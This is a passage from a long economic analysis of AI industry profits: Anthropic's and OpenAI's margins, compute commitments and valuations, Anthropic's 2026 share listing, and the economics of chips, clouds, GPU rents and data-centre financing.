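Anthropic's compute figure includes training and research, which gross margin leaves out, so that figure alone doesn't give its gross margin. If every machine had been serving customers, the margin after compute would have been 52 percent in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third. Some of the machines were doing research, so the true margins must be higher, at least before other direct costs such as the cloud stores' cut.

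How much higher the gross margin is depends on how Anthropic divides its compute between serving customers and research and training, which the total doesn't show. Peterson cites a September press report that the margin was above 80 percent before training costs and the cloud stores' cut. If serving costs are nearly all compute, a margin of 80 percent means Anthropic spent about 3.4 billion dollars on serving customers in the third quarter and 6.5 billion on research and training. At 70 percent, the lower limit that Nishball and colleagues estimated for inference, the split is about 5.1 and 4.8 billion. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) had inferred a gross margin of only about 44 percent for the second quarter. A figure that low is consistent with the accounts only if almost all the compute served customers and the cloud stores' cut counts as a direct cost.

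The split matters for premise 2, which predicts that prices will fall to marginal cost. With a gross margin of 80 percent, Anthropic could cut its prices by four fifths before it lost money on serving customers, so its prices are still far above marginal cost. But it couldn't cut them nearly that much and still pay for the research that produces its next model.

Competition has already cost Anthropic revenue. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and discounts took about 600 million dollars off its third-quarter revenue, and without them compute would have taken 56 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58. The share rose by 10 cents, so lower prices explain about 2 cents of the rise, and the other 8 must come from the cost or the amount of compute.

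### Compute rented at short notice

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Deutscher. Third-quarter demand was higher than it had expected, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. According to the prospectus, this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts and was a main cause of the operating loss.

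The 5.0 billion is the whole bill for this compute, including the extra cost of renting late. If the unexplained 8 cents came entirely from the higher price, renting late added about 1.4 billion, a premium of about 40 percent over the 3.6 billion the same machines would have cost under long contracts. The true premium would be smaller if Anthropic also spent a larger share of its revenue on research that quarter, and larger if its models became cheaper to run.

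About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was on short-term contracts. As in the earlier example of a shortage, renting late passed some of the profit to the owners of the machines. Anthropic's margin fell mostly because of what its suppliers charged and only a little because rivals undercut it, although one quarter is a short time to judge by.

### Commitments that cannot be cancelled

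By its November amendment, Anthropic had committed to long-term purchases and leases worth about 895 billion dollars, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Leases with Google and Broadcom make up almost a third of the total, and deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than 100 billion dollars each, according to Deutscher. Some of the money is for Anthropic's own data centres.

Sacra reports that about 70 billion dollars of the contract payments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about 448 billion in total before 2031, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, the payments average about 116 billion a year until the end of 2030, three times Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the third quarter. At the third quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, that would correspond to revenue of about 200 billion a year.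 This is consistent with a Reuters report, cited by Peterson, that Anthropic forecasts revenue of 190 to 200 billion for 2028. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was 80 billion at the end of October.

Tully looked at seven of the contracts, together worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. It must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it.

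A long fixed-price contract for compute leaves a model company worse off when demand falls but protects it when compute becomes more expensive. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 dollars and spends 58 on compute and 27 on everything else, leaving a profit of 15. If customers buy a fifth less and the company can return a fifth of its machines, revenue falls to 80 and compute spending to 46.40, so it still earns 6.60. If it has to keep paying for all the machines, it loses 5. If demand holds but the market price of machines rises by half, a company that rents month by month pays 87 for compute and loses 14, while one with a long contract still earns 15.

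Anthropic is more at risk from slow sales growth than from falling sales. If 70 percent of the later payments are fixed, as in those seven contracts, it would owe about 81 billion dollars a year, enough to use up its entire revenue at October's pace. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly argues that the company will easily be able to pay if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is close to saturation.

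At the end of September, Anthropic had agreed to spend 895 billion dollars but had only 13.8 billion dollars of revenue under contract that it had not yet earned. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. According to Peterson's sources, many of its large customers had no long-term contract in 2025. Customers who can easily change models are a bigger threat to a company when its costs are fixed.

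Some contracts can be cancelled early. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement, disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029 and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can leave if demand weakens, but SpaceX can also leave if someone else offers more. Under a contract that can't be cancelled, the model company takes on the cloud company's risk of idle machines in exchange for a lower price and a secure supply.

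Anthropic reported that it had 146.6 billion dollars in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public.

### OpenAI's accounts

Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $34.0 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Half of the spending went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of compute.

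| OpenAI in 2025, billions of dollars | Total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.5 | 6.0 | 81% |
| Research and development | 19.2 | 10.6 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.7 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Administration | 1.6 | 0.04 | 3% |
| **All costs** | **34.0** | **17.2** | **51%** |

These accounts separate the cost of revenue from research, so they give a gross margin, which was 43 percent in 2025 and 28 percent in 2024. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were not all for computing, because they also include a share of OpenAI's revenue, which is due until 2030 and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's income from OpenAI has kept growing. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded 24.1 billion dollars of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. How much of that Microsoft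 keeps as profit is a question about data centres, the layer below the models.

In 2025 OpenAI lost 1.60 dollars for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic lost about 1.75, but their results have since diverged. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 10 billion dollars. Its adjusted operating loss still widened, from 10.1 to 10.9 billion. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that the adjusted loss excludes 2.6 billion in share-based pay. OpenAI's adjusted margin was −109 percent, while Anthropic's was 15 percent.

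On these adjusted figures, OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the quarter and Anthropic about $14 billion, although Anthropic's revenue was much larger. One likely reason is that OpenAI serves many people for free. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, while OpenAI had reported about 50 million consumer subscribers in February. Differences in accounting don't explain the gap. If Anthropic booked its cloud sales net, its third-quarter revenue would be 6 to 10 percent lower by Axios' estimate, and compute would take 62 to 65 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58, but its profit in dollars would be the same. It is hard to generalise about the profitability of "the model layer" when two companies with similar products have such different results.

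OpenAI expects to keep losing money for years. Peterson cites a September Financial Times report on a private presentation in which OpenAI projected that its operations and investments would consume 278 billion dollars more than they brought in between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI also forecast 856 billion of spending on compute and revenue of 350 billion in 2030, which would be seven times the annualised 50 billion it reported in October 2026. OpenAI was raising money, so its growth forecast is probably optimistic.

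### Does a model repay the research behind it?

An AI company can lose money every year even though each of its models earns back more than it cost. This can happen if research spending triples every year, because part of the money earned from today's models goes into the next ones, which have brought in nothing yet.

The published figures aren't split by model, but comparing each year's research spending with the next year's gross profit gives a rough test of whether models earn back their development costs. OpenAI spent 7.8 billion dollars on research and development in 2024 and earned a gross profit of 5.6 billion in 2025, so the models that came out of that research earned back about 70 percent of its cost. To earn back the 19.2 billion it spent on research in 2025 at the same gross margin, OpenAI would need revenue of about 45 billion in 2026. Its revenue for the second and third quarters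 combined was less than 17 billion, so it will probably fall short again unless its margin has improved a lot.

Anthropic's total operating expenses in 2025 were 12.65 billion dollars. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded its computing costs, including those of research for later models, by 14.4 billion dollars. But after staff costs and donation charges, it had an operating loss of 1.3 billion dollars.

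The one-year delay is arbitrary. Some research takes longer to reach a product, and the work behind a small update may be only a few months old. A shorter delay would make Anthropic's result look worse, because its spending has grown quickly. The test also depends on customers in 2026 paying for research done in 2025, and they would stop if open-weight models caught up within a few months and the price of the older model collapsed.

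### The revenue that would justify the valuations

Investors who buy shares in these companies are paying for profits that do not exist yet. Peterson uses a reverse valuation to find out how large those profits would have to be. This method starts with the price and solves for the growth that would make it fair, whereas an ordinary valuation forecasts a company's cash flow and calculates what it is worth today.

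The unknown in the calculation is revenue in the tenth year. Revenue grows at a steady rate from today's level to that figure. In each year the company keeps a share of it as free cash, which is what remains after operating costs, tax and investment, including the cost of new models. Peterson assumes that this share (the cash margin) begins at −10 percent and rises evenly to its final level. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, so the calculation divides each year's amount by (1 + required return) once for every year of waiting. In words:

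value today = the discounted cash of years 1 to 10 + the discounted value of all later cash

Peterson assumes that cash grows 2 percent a year after year eleven. As of year ten, the cash from year eleven onward is worth year eleven's cash divided by the difference between the required return and that growth rate.

For OpenAI, a target of 852 billion dollars, a required return of 15 percent and a final margin of 25 percent imply revenue of 1.32 trillion in year ten, or 330 billion of free cash. Free cash in year eleven is about 337 billion. Dividing that by 13 percent gives 2.6 trillion, which, discounted over ten years, is worth about 640 billion today, or three quarters of the target.

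| Required revenue in year ten, billions of dollars | OpenAI at 852 billion | Anthropic at 965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Return of 15%, margin of 25% | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| Return of 15%, margin of 40% | 797 | 879 |
| Return of 10%, margin of 25% | 571 | 638 |
| Return of 10%, margin of 40% | 347 | 386 |
| Return of 15%, margin of 25%, later cash worth half as much | 2,168 | 2,389 |

The required return matters most. A stream of cash that starts with 1 dollar in year eleven is worth 1.90 dollars today at a required return of 15 percent, and 4.82 dollars at 10 percent. Doubling today's revenue lowers the required figure by only 2 or 3 percent, because the next few years contribute little to the total. A quarter of unexpectedly fast growth should therefore change the valuation very little, unless it also changes investors' expectations for the 2030s.

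Halving the value of the later cash raises the requirement by about 63 percent. This line of the table is the most relevant to the argument about commodities, because if rivals catch up in the 2030s and competition wears away the profit, the companies have to earn far more before then.

Early losses matter less. When Peterson replaces OpenAI's first five years with the projected deficit of $278 billion, the requirement rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

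To judge whether the margins are realistic, Peterson compares them with those of two companies. ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, had a cash margin of 34.5 percent in its 2025 financial year, and the consulting company Accenture had one of 15.6 percent. A margin of 25 percent lies between the two, and 40 percent would exceed ServiceNow's. Anthropic's free cash flow was already about 21 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. But it had spent only 482 million dollars on equipment in that time, which surprised Tully, and it is about to buy a great deal more.

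The market also has to be large enough. In the demanding case, the two companies together need to collect 2.79 trillion dollars in year ten. If the world spent 5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036, that would be 56 percent of the total. The research firm Gartner forecasts about 1 trillion of such spending for 2026, although it may be counting some money twice.

Peterson acknowledges two limits to the exercise. A funding round sets the price of preferred shares, which carry protections that other shares lack, so applying that price to the whole company can overstate its worth. Peterson counts only what customers pay for access to models, although the companies also hope to earn money from advertising, ownership stakes and fees for results.

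### The flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic had planned to sell them at between 70 and 78 dollars, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but charged 83. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that they opened at 111.50 dollars, 34 percent above the offer price, and had eased to about 107 by midday. The opening price valued the company at more than 2 trillion dollars, compared with roughly 1.5 trillion at the offer price. Including a private placement, Anthropic raised 107.3 billion dollars in the largest listing on record.

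Peterson had already calculated the revenue Anthropic would need in year ten to justify a value of 2 trillion dollars. It would need 3.12 trillion with a required return of 15 percent and a margin of 25 percent, or 820 billion with a required return of 10 percent and a margin of 40 percent. Starting from annualised revenue of 80 billion, revenue would have to grow about 44 percent a year for ten years in the first case and 26 percent in the second. Anthropic also has some 240 billion in cash and investments after the sale, so the business itself has to be worth only about 1.76 trillion, which lowers both revenue requirements by about an eighth.

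Few people who bought Anthropic shares at 111.50 dollars can have believed that model companies will end up selling at cost. If anything, that price implies that Anthropic will keep a wide margin for decades. In October, however, the research firm New Constructs put the company's value at as little as 144 billion dollars, about a fourteenth of its value at the opening price. The next few quarters' results can't confirm either figure, because most of the company's estimated value depends on earnings after the tenth year.

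The buyers in the private placement included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic has committed about 121 billion dollars to Google's cloud, and Alphabet owns Google, so part of Alphabet's investment will probably come back to it as payment for compute.

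## Chips, clouds and data centres: who profits from scarce computing power

Anthropic spent 9.9 billion dollars on compute in the third quarter of 2026. According to premise 4b, its suppliers will keep much of this money as profit because compute is scarce. The cloud companies pay part of it to chip designers, chip manufacturers, memory makers and the owners of sites and power. In late 2026 all of these suppliers were selling during the same shortage, but Nvidia kept two thirds of its revenue as operating profit while CoreWeave, a neocloud, lost money.

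### What each kind of supplier earns

| Business | Sign of profit | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Operating profit 67% of revenue, August to October 2026 | A design with familiar software, and reserved factory capacity |
| Chip manufacturer (TSMC) | Operating profit 51% of revenue, July to September 2025 | Factories for the most advanced chips |
| Memory suppliers | Prices up sixfold in the year to May 2026 | Factory capacity |
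| Hyperscalers | Operating profit 35% of revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and 24% at Google Cloud, July to September 2025 | Cheap finance, and customers who find it expensive to leave |
| Neocloud (CoreWeave) | Operating profit 6% of revenue but a net loss of 19%, July to September 2026 | Machines that are ready to use now |
| Owners of sites and power | Sharp rises in power companies' shares in 2024 | Connections to enough electricity |

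The margins for TSMC, AWS and Google Cloud come from their 2025 quarterly results, so they are a year older than Nvidia's and CoreWeave's.

Nvidia reported revenue of 115.8 billion dollars for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, and its research, sales and administration cost only 9.2 billion. Nvidia has also booked a very large share of the available factory capacity. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), its commitments to suppliers rose from 279 to 390 billion dollars in one quarter. The new total equals nine months of sales at the pace Nvidia forecasts for the end of the year, so Nvidia, like Anthropic, has made commitments that depend on demand lasting.

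Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, and the price of memory may be one reason. Nishball and colleagues expected it to pay about 10 dollars per gigabyte for the memory modules in Vera Rubin, its newest system. Nvidia would have to resell each gigabyte for 40 dollars to earn a gross margin of 75 percent. They argued that it could reasonably ask for a 60 percent margin, which means a price of 25 dollars. If memory sold at that margin made up a quarter of Nvidia's sales and everything else still earned 75 percent, the overall margin would be about 71 percent.

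The memory makers' gains depend on the shortage more than Nvidia's do. Several companies make nearly interchangeable memory, so its price can fall as fast as it rose. TSMC has much less competition. Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Amazon's chip designers all want its N3 generation of production lines. Nishball and colleagues expected demand for those lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026.

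Joshi (2026), in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, reports that quarterly cloud revenue rose 37 percent to 42.2 billion dollars at AWS, 32 percent to 39.3 billion at Microsoft and 82 percent to 24.8 billion at Google. These totals include ordinary storage and computing, and revenue growth is a poor guide to the profit on AI. Profits also look better while investment is rising, because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest 745 billion dollars in 2026. If all of that bought equipment with a five-year life, it would add 149 billion a year to their costs, or about a third of the three clouds' combined annual revenue. The actual charge will be smaller because buildings last longer than chips, and part of it belongs to Meta, which isn't one of the three. But the companies have already spent the cash, and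 Alphabet's free cash flow has turned negative for the first time since it listed its shares.

CoreWeave's accounts show most clearly what renting out chips costs. In the second quarter of 2026, its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay was 59 percent of revenue. Depreciation reduced that to 5 percent, and after interest it made a net loss of 24 percent of revenue. By the third quarter, revenue had grown to 3.66 billion dollars and operating profit was 207 million, but interest cost 846 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Some of this loss comes from growth, since a new data centre costs money before its customers start paying.

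### The profit on one rented chip

An invented example shows why the results vary so much. Suppose a chip costs 40,000 dollars installed, including its share of the server, the network and the building, and lasts five years. The owner spends 4,000 dollars a year on electricity, staff and repairs, and rents the chip out for 80 percent of the time, or 7,008 hours a year.

At a rent of 3 dollars an hour, the chip brings in about 21,000 dollars a year. After 4,000 in running costs and 8,000 in depreciation, the owner makes a profit of about 9,000. If the rent halves to 1.50 an hour, the chip brings in 10,500 but the costs stay the same, so the owner loses about 1,500.

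| Rent per hour | Yearly profit after depreciation | Yearly return over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $9,000 | 32% |
| $2.74 | $7,200 | 26% |
| $2.35 | $4,500 | 17% |
| $1.70 | −$100 | 0% |
| $1.50 | −$1,500 | −6% |

The last column shows the internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the cash the chip earns, after running costs, exactly repays its purchase price. To earn 10 percent, the owner needs a rent of about 2.08 dollars.

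An owner who has already bought the chip would go on renting it out at 1.50 dollars an hour, since it still brings in 6,500 dollars a year more than it costs to run. Switching it off makes sense only if the rent falls below 57 cents an hour. If too many companies buy chips, competition can therefore push the rent far below what they need to recover the purchase price, just as it can push the price of tokens below what would repay a training run.

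The same example shows why power is valuable to a chip owner. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of a Rubin system at about 38 dollars per watt, so 40,000 dollars of equipment draws roughly 1 kilowatt. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 740 dollars a year. At a rent of 3 dollars an hour, waiting an extra month for a grid connection costs the chip owner about 1,400 dollars. The chip owner would therefore gain by paying double for electricity for almost two years to get the chip running a month sooner. The owner of a site that already has power can ask for a large part of that gain, as long as rival sites would take longer. Investors noticed this early, and in 2024 shares in the power producer Vistra rose 265 percent and those of GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, rose 146 percent.

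### Rental prices since 2025

The standard price to watch is the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Until late 2025, most observers expected it to fall steeply because Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, did the same work more cheaply, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Instead it rose from 1.70 dollars in October 2025 to about 2.35, according to Parameter, citing SemiAnalysis data from more than 100 market participants. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026.

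Rents were higher still in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of neocloud transactions stood at 2.74 dollars an hour, while the median of 36 advertised offers was 3.53 dollars. The transaction index is the better guide to an owner's income because advertised prices can exceed what customers pay. It was 61 percent above the low of October 2025, though that low comes from a different index, which may cover different kinds of contract.

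With the costs in the example, an owner would have broken even at the October 2025 rental price and earned 26 percent a year at the October 2026 price. Real H100 owners paid different amounts at different times, but any owner with fixed costs also gains when rents rise.

### The dispute over how long chips last

SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts used to criticise neoclouds and hyperscalers for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, because a longer assumed life raises reported profit. The table shows how much it raises profit for the same chip rented at 2.35 dollars an hour.

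| Assumed life | Depreciation per year | Profit per year | Rent needed for a 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,300 | −$900 | $2.87 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $2,500 | $2.37 |
| 5 years | $8,000 | $4,500 | $2.08 |
| 6 years | $6,700 | $5,800 | $1.88 |

The assumed lifespan of equipment can determine whether a company reports a profit. CoreWeave's depreciation in the second quarter was about 1.4 billion dollars, and its adjusted operating profit was 128 million. If it spreads the cost of its equipment over six years and the right figure is five, depreciation should have been about 280 million dollars higher, which would turn the profit into a loss of about 150 million.

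The critics argue mainly that competition from newer chips can make an old chip worthless while it still works. Nishball and colleagues calculated rents per petaflop, or a million billion operations a second. A Rubin system could rent for 28 cents an hour per petaflop and still earn its owner the usual return, while a Blackwell system rented for about 70 cents. If customers could get as many Rubin chips as they wanted, Blackwell owners would have to cut their prices by 60 percent to keep those customers. The rent of 3 dollars in the example would drop to 1.20, and the owner would lose about 3,600 dollars a year.

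The H100's history since late 2025 is evidence against a useful life of only three years, because the 2022 chip was renting for more in its fourth year than in its third. But it kept its value because customers could not get enough of the newer chips. When the shortage ends, rents will probably fall and old chips will lose their customers sooner, so an owner who assumed a six-year life could have overestimated both the income and the lifespan. Long contracts protect some owners, because a model company that has promised to pay for five years must keep paying the agreed rent even if a better chip appears in the third year.

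### Who collects the scarcity rent

Nishball and colleagues estimate how much extra profit the shortage creates and who gets it. They first calculate the lowest rent at which a neocloud would install a Rubin system. Neocloud projects typically earn 15 to 19 percent a year, and to earn 15.6 percent on Rubin the owner needs $4.92 an hour per chip on a five-year contract. They then calculate the highest rent a customer would pay, which is $12.25 an hour. At that rent, Rubin would cost as much per petaflop as Blackwell, so the customer would gain nothing by switching.

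The sellers and the customer can split the 7.33-dollar gap between these two prices in any proportion. At a rent of 4.92 dollars an hour, the customer, often a model company, keeps all of it. At 8 dollars, the neocloud earns 38 percent a year and the customer keeps 4.25 dollars an hour. Nvidia could also take a share by charging more for the system, which would raise the neocloud's minimum rent. Nishball and colleagues think it could raise the price by about 40 percent and still leave customers much better off.

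The upper limit of 12.25 dollars is less certain than the lower one because it depends on advertised speeds and on Blackwell rents staying where they were during the shortage. If chips became plentiful, Blackwell rents would fall, and so would the most anyone would pay for Rubin.

In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues concluded that the model companies were collecting most of the extra profit from scarce computing power because Nvidia and TSMC had chosen to charge less than they could. They attribute Nvidia's restraint to antitrust scrutiny and to the risk that high prices would drive customers to other chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. TSMC has traditionally kept its prices steady in good years and protected its profits in bad ones. Nishball and colleagues call this a strategic error, and report that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more. Higher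 wafer prices would hurt Nvidia's poorer competitors most. Either company could still raise its prices, so part of the model companies' margin depends on their suppliers' decisions.

Since then some of the extra profit seems to have moved to the owners of machines. Anthropic, for example, used expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that customers used 79 percent more tokens than in October at prices 39 percent lower on average, while GPU rents rose. A model company that rents GPUs by the month and sells by the token would have paid more rent and received less for each token. But it may have needed fewer machine hours per token, especially if customers were choosing smaller models, so these figures don't show how much its margin fell.

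The dispute over how long the shortage will last is partly about how fast supply can grow. Nishball and colleagues point out that memory factories and TSMC's most advanced lines are nearly full, while Narayanan and Kapur rely partly on better algorithms. Software can increase the supply of tokens. In SemiAnalysis' own tests, three software improvements raised the output of the same Blackwell chip from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000.

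Whether greater efficiency ends the shortage depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If the machine time needed per token halves, the price halves with it, and customers buy twice as many tokens, they need as many machines as before. If they buy fewer than that, some machines fall idle, and if they buy more, the shortage gets worse. OpenRouter's latest measure of price elasticity, 1.2, is close to 1, the point where demand for machines stays the same. On that evidence, efficiency alone would not have ended the shortage in 2026, and the outcome depends more on how fast factories expand and how many new uses customers find.

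In *The commoditization of AI models and compute*, Frawley (2026), who writes for RBC Wealth Management, expects renting out compute to become like selling oil or electricity, essential but not very profitable. Frawley cites a Bloomberg report that Meta had considered selling spare capacity, which Meta has not confirmed. This evidence is ambiguous, since a company might sell capacity because it has built too much or because rents are unusually high. Rents were still rising four months after Frawley wrote, though that doesn't refute a forecast about the long run.

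### How much revenue the investment needs

Narayanan and Kapur estimate that repaying an investment of 4 to 8 trillion dollars would take 16 to 32 trillion of revenue a year, which is too high because it counts the equipment twice. The rented chip gives a more realistic figure. At the rent that earns its owner 10 percent a year, it brings in about 14,550 dollars a year, or 36 cents for each dollar invested. At that rate, 4 to 8 trillion dollars of machines would need to bring in 1.5 to 2.9 trillion a year, or 2 to 4 trillion if they last three years and 1.3 to 2.6 trillion if they last six. By comparison, the three largest clouds bring in about 425 billion a year from all their services, at the pace Joshi reports.

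End customers would have to spend more than this, because the companies between them and the data centres have other costs too. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter. If all end customers bought compute through companies like Anthropic, they would have to spend a total of 2.5 to 5 trillion dollars a year.

This estimate is too high for two other reasons. The companies will not use all the machines at once, since chips bought in 2026 may be obsolete by 2031. The hyperscalers also use some of their machines for search, advertising and other businesses that already make money. Even so, the required revenue is several times what the industry earns now, and the industry has to earn it within a few years.

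If the expected revenue doesn't arrive, the owners of the machines and their lenders will lose money first. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers are paid when they sell the equipment, and they keep that money even if a cloud company's investment fails. They would suffer later, when new orders stopped.

### Railways, fibre and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur support their forecast with the history of six industries that needed huge amounts of capital: railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, companies that built the infrastructure mostly earned thin margins or went bankrupt, while the businesses that used it prospered. They cite the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that companies that build new infrastructure rarely survive long enough to profit from it.

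In America, demand for railways exceeded capacity for decades, whereas Britain had a speculative railway mania in the 1840s. American railway capital returned an estimated 15 percent a year until 1860, counting direct and indirect returns. Later the network caught up with demand, competition cut prices and many companies failed. A chip lasts perhaps five years, so a much shorter shortage would be enough to repay the cost of chips bought at its start.

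Fibre is a closer parallel to the argument about efficiency. In the late 1990s the capacity of telecommunications networks grew 186,000-fold in seven years, largely because new equipment allowed each strand of glass to carry far more data. Prices crashed, and companies lost about 2 trillion dollars of market value. The unused fibre stayed in the ground and later owners bought it cheaply, whereas surplus chips lose their value within a few years. This faster loss of value would shorten a glut of compute, but it also means that an owner cannot simply wait for demand to return.

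Airlines look most like neoclouds. They buy similar machines from a few manufacturers, usually with borrowed money, and an extra passenger costs them little once a flight is scheduled. Their net margins are typically 2 to 4 percent, and they often earn less than their cost of capital.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, attributes much of this history to regulation. By their account, he thinks governments prevented railway, electricity and telecommunications companies from keeping the surplus that their networks created. If so, these precedents are a weak guide to data centres, because no regulator sets the price of renting a chip.

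Regulation best explains the low profits of electricity utilities, which often had local monopolies and whose prices regulators limited. It is a less convincing explanation for railways, fibre and airlines. Many American railways failed in the 1870s, before Congress created a national railway regulator in 1887. The price of long-distance fibre capacity crashed because companies had built too much. The American government stopped setting air fares in 1978, and airlines' margins have remained thin. Competition therefore seems enough to ruin the owners of interchangeable equipment, and it is the main danger for neoclouds. Regulation matters more to monopolies, and Nishball and colleagues think fear of it already keeps Nvidia's prices down.

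The two exceptions, cloud computing and TSMC, stayed profitable in different ways. Cloud companies tied customers in with services that work only on their own systems, charges for moving data out (egress fees) and discounts for committing to spend a certain amount. TSMC relied on its near-monopoly. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a business with heavy capital costs can stay profitable only if it ties its customers in, as software companies do, or faces few competitors.

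Hyperscalers can keep some AI customers more easily than others. A company that already stores its data with AWS and uses an AI model through the same account is hard to win away. Model companies, which are among the biggest buyers of compute, are harder to keep. Anthropic, for example, already buys from several clouds and can send its next order to whichever offers the best terms. CoreWeave has no comparable hold on its customers once their contracts end.

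### Who is lending the money

The cost of borrowing affects a data centre's profit almost as much as the rent does. Joshi, a professor at IMD Business School, argues that as models become interchangeable, the advantage will go to the companies that can finance, build and run infrastructure most cheaply.

CoreWeave pays very different interest rates on different kinds of debt. At the end of September it had about 46.9 billion dollars of debt. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that it was discussing a new loan backed by customer contracts at 7 to 7.5 percent, about half the yield on its junk bonds. Its finance chief said the company would not issue more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. Lenders would accept a lower rate because a signed contract gives them a better claim on future money than CoreWeave's general promise to pay.

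The interest rate can decide whether the rented chip makes a profit. Suppose the owner borrows 32,000 of the 40,000 dollars. At a rent of 2.35 dollars an hour, the chip makes about 4,500 dollars a year before interest. At 7.25 percent, the interest is about 2,300 dollars in the first year, and the owner makes a profit. At 14.5 percent, it is about 4,600 dollars, and the owner loses money. Nishball and colleagues estimate a typical project return of 15.6 percent, barely above what CoreWeave pays on its junk bonds.

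Smaller buyers also pay more for equipment. Nishball and colleagues found that Nvidia could charge a neocloud up to twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same network switch. They estimate that the difference in networking raises the cost of a complete cluster by about 10 percent. Hyperscalers can design their own networks, and some can use their own chips.

CoreWeave's defence is that customers had signed contracts worth 132.5 billion dollars by the end of September, up from 104 billion in June. The company expected about 9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. If it kept 10 percent of the contracts' value as operating profit, it would earn about 13 billion dollars, which would cover less than four years of interest at the third quarter's rate. It needs higher margins or cheaper debt. Its adjusted operating margin rose from 5 percent to more than 10 percent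 between the second and third quarters, but it plans to spend 37 to 39 billion dollars on equipment and buildings in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue.

Larger companies also rely on outside finance. Joshi reports that Google arranged 200 billion dollars in financing with Broadcom, Apollo, Blackstone and Morgan Stanley to pay for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Nvidia is working with Apollo, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others to raise more than 500 billion dollars for AI infrastructure. A chip designer that helps its customers borrow sells more chips now, but its future sales depend more on whether those customers can repay.

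Nvidia's sales have shifted towards customers outside the largest clouds. In the quarter to October, sales to hyperscalers were 60.1 billion dollars, which implies growth of about 71 percent over the year. Sales to other data centre customers, including neoclouds and industrial companies, almost tripled to 47.5 billion. Many neoclouds depend on debt, so a rise in interest rates or a few failed loans could reduce Nvidia's orders even if AI use did not fall.

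Investors lost confidence in chip companies during the autumn, even though rents were rising. The PHLX index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 13 percent after it announced record results in November, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). An accounting investigation by the American securities regulator and changes in the company's leadership had also drawn attention, so the fall may not have reflected doubts about the shortage. But Nvidia's forecast also gave investors a reason to sell. It predicted revenue of 130 billion dollars in the next quarter, an increase of 12 percent, but that quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent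 in the quarter just ended.

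## What the harness adds to a model, and how easily it can be copied

According to premise 4a, the other expected winners are the application companies, which own two scarce things, the harness and the customer relationship. The harness is easier to test, because anyone can run the same model in two harnesses and compare the results.

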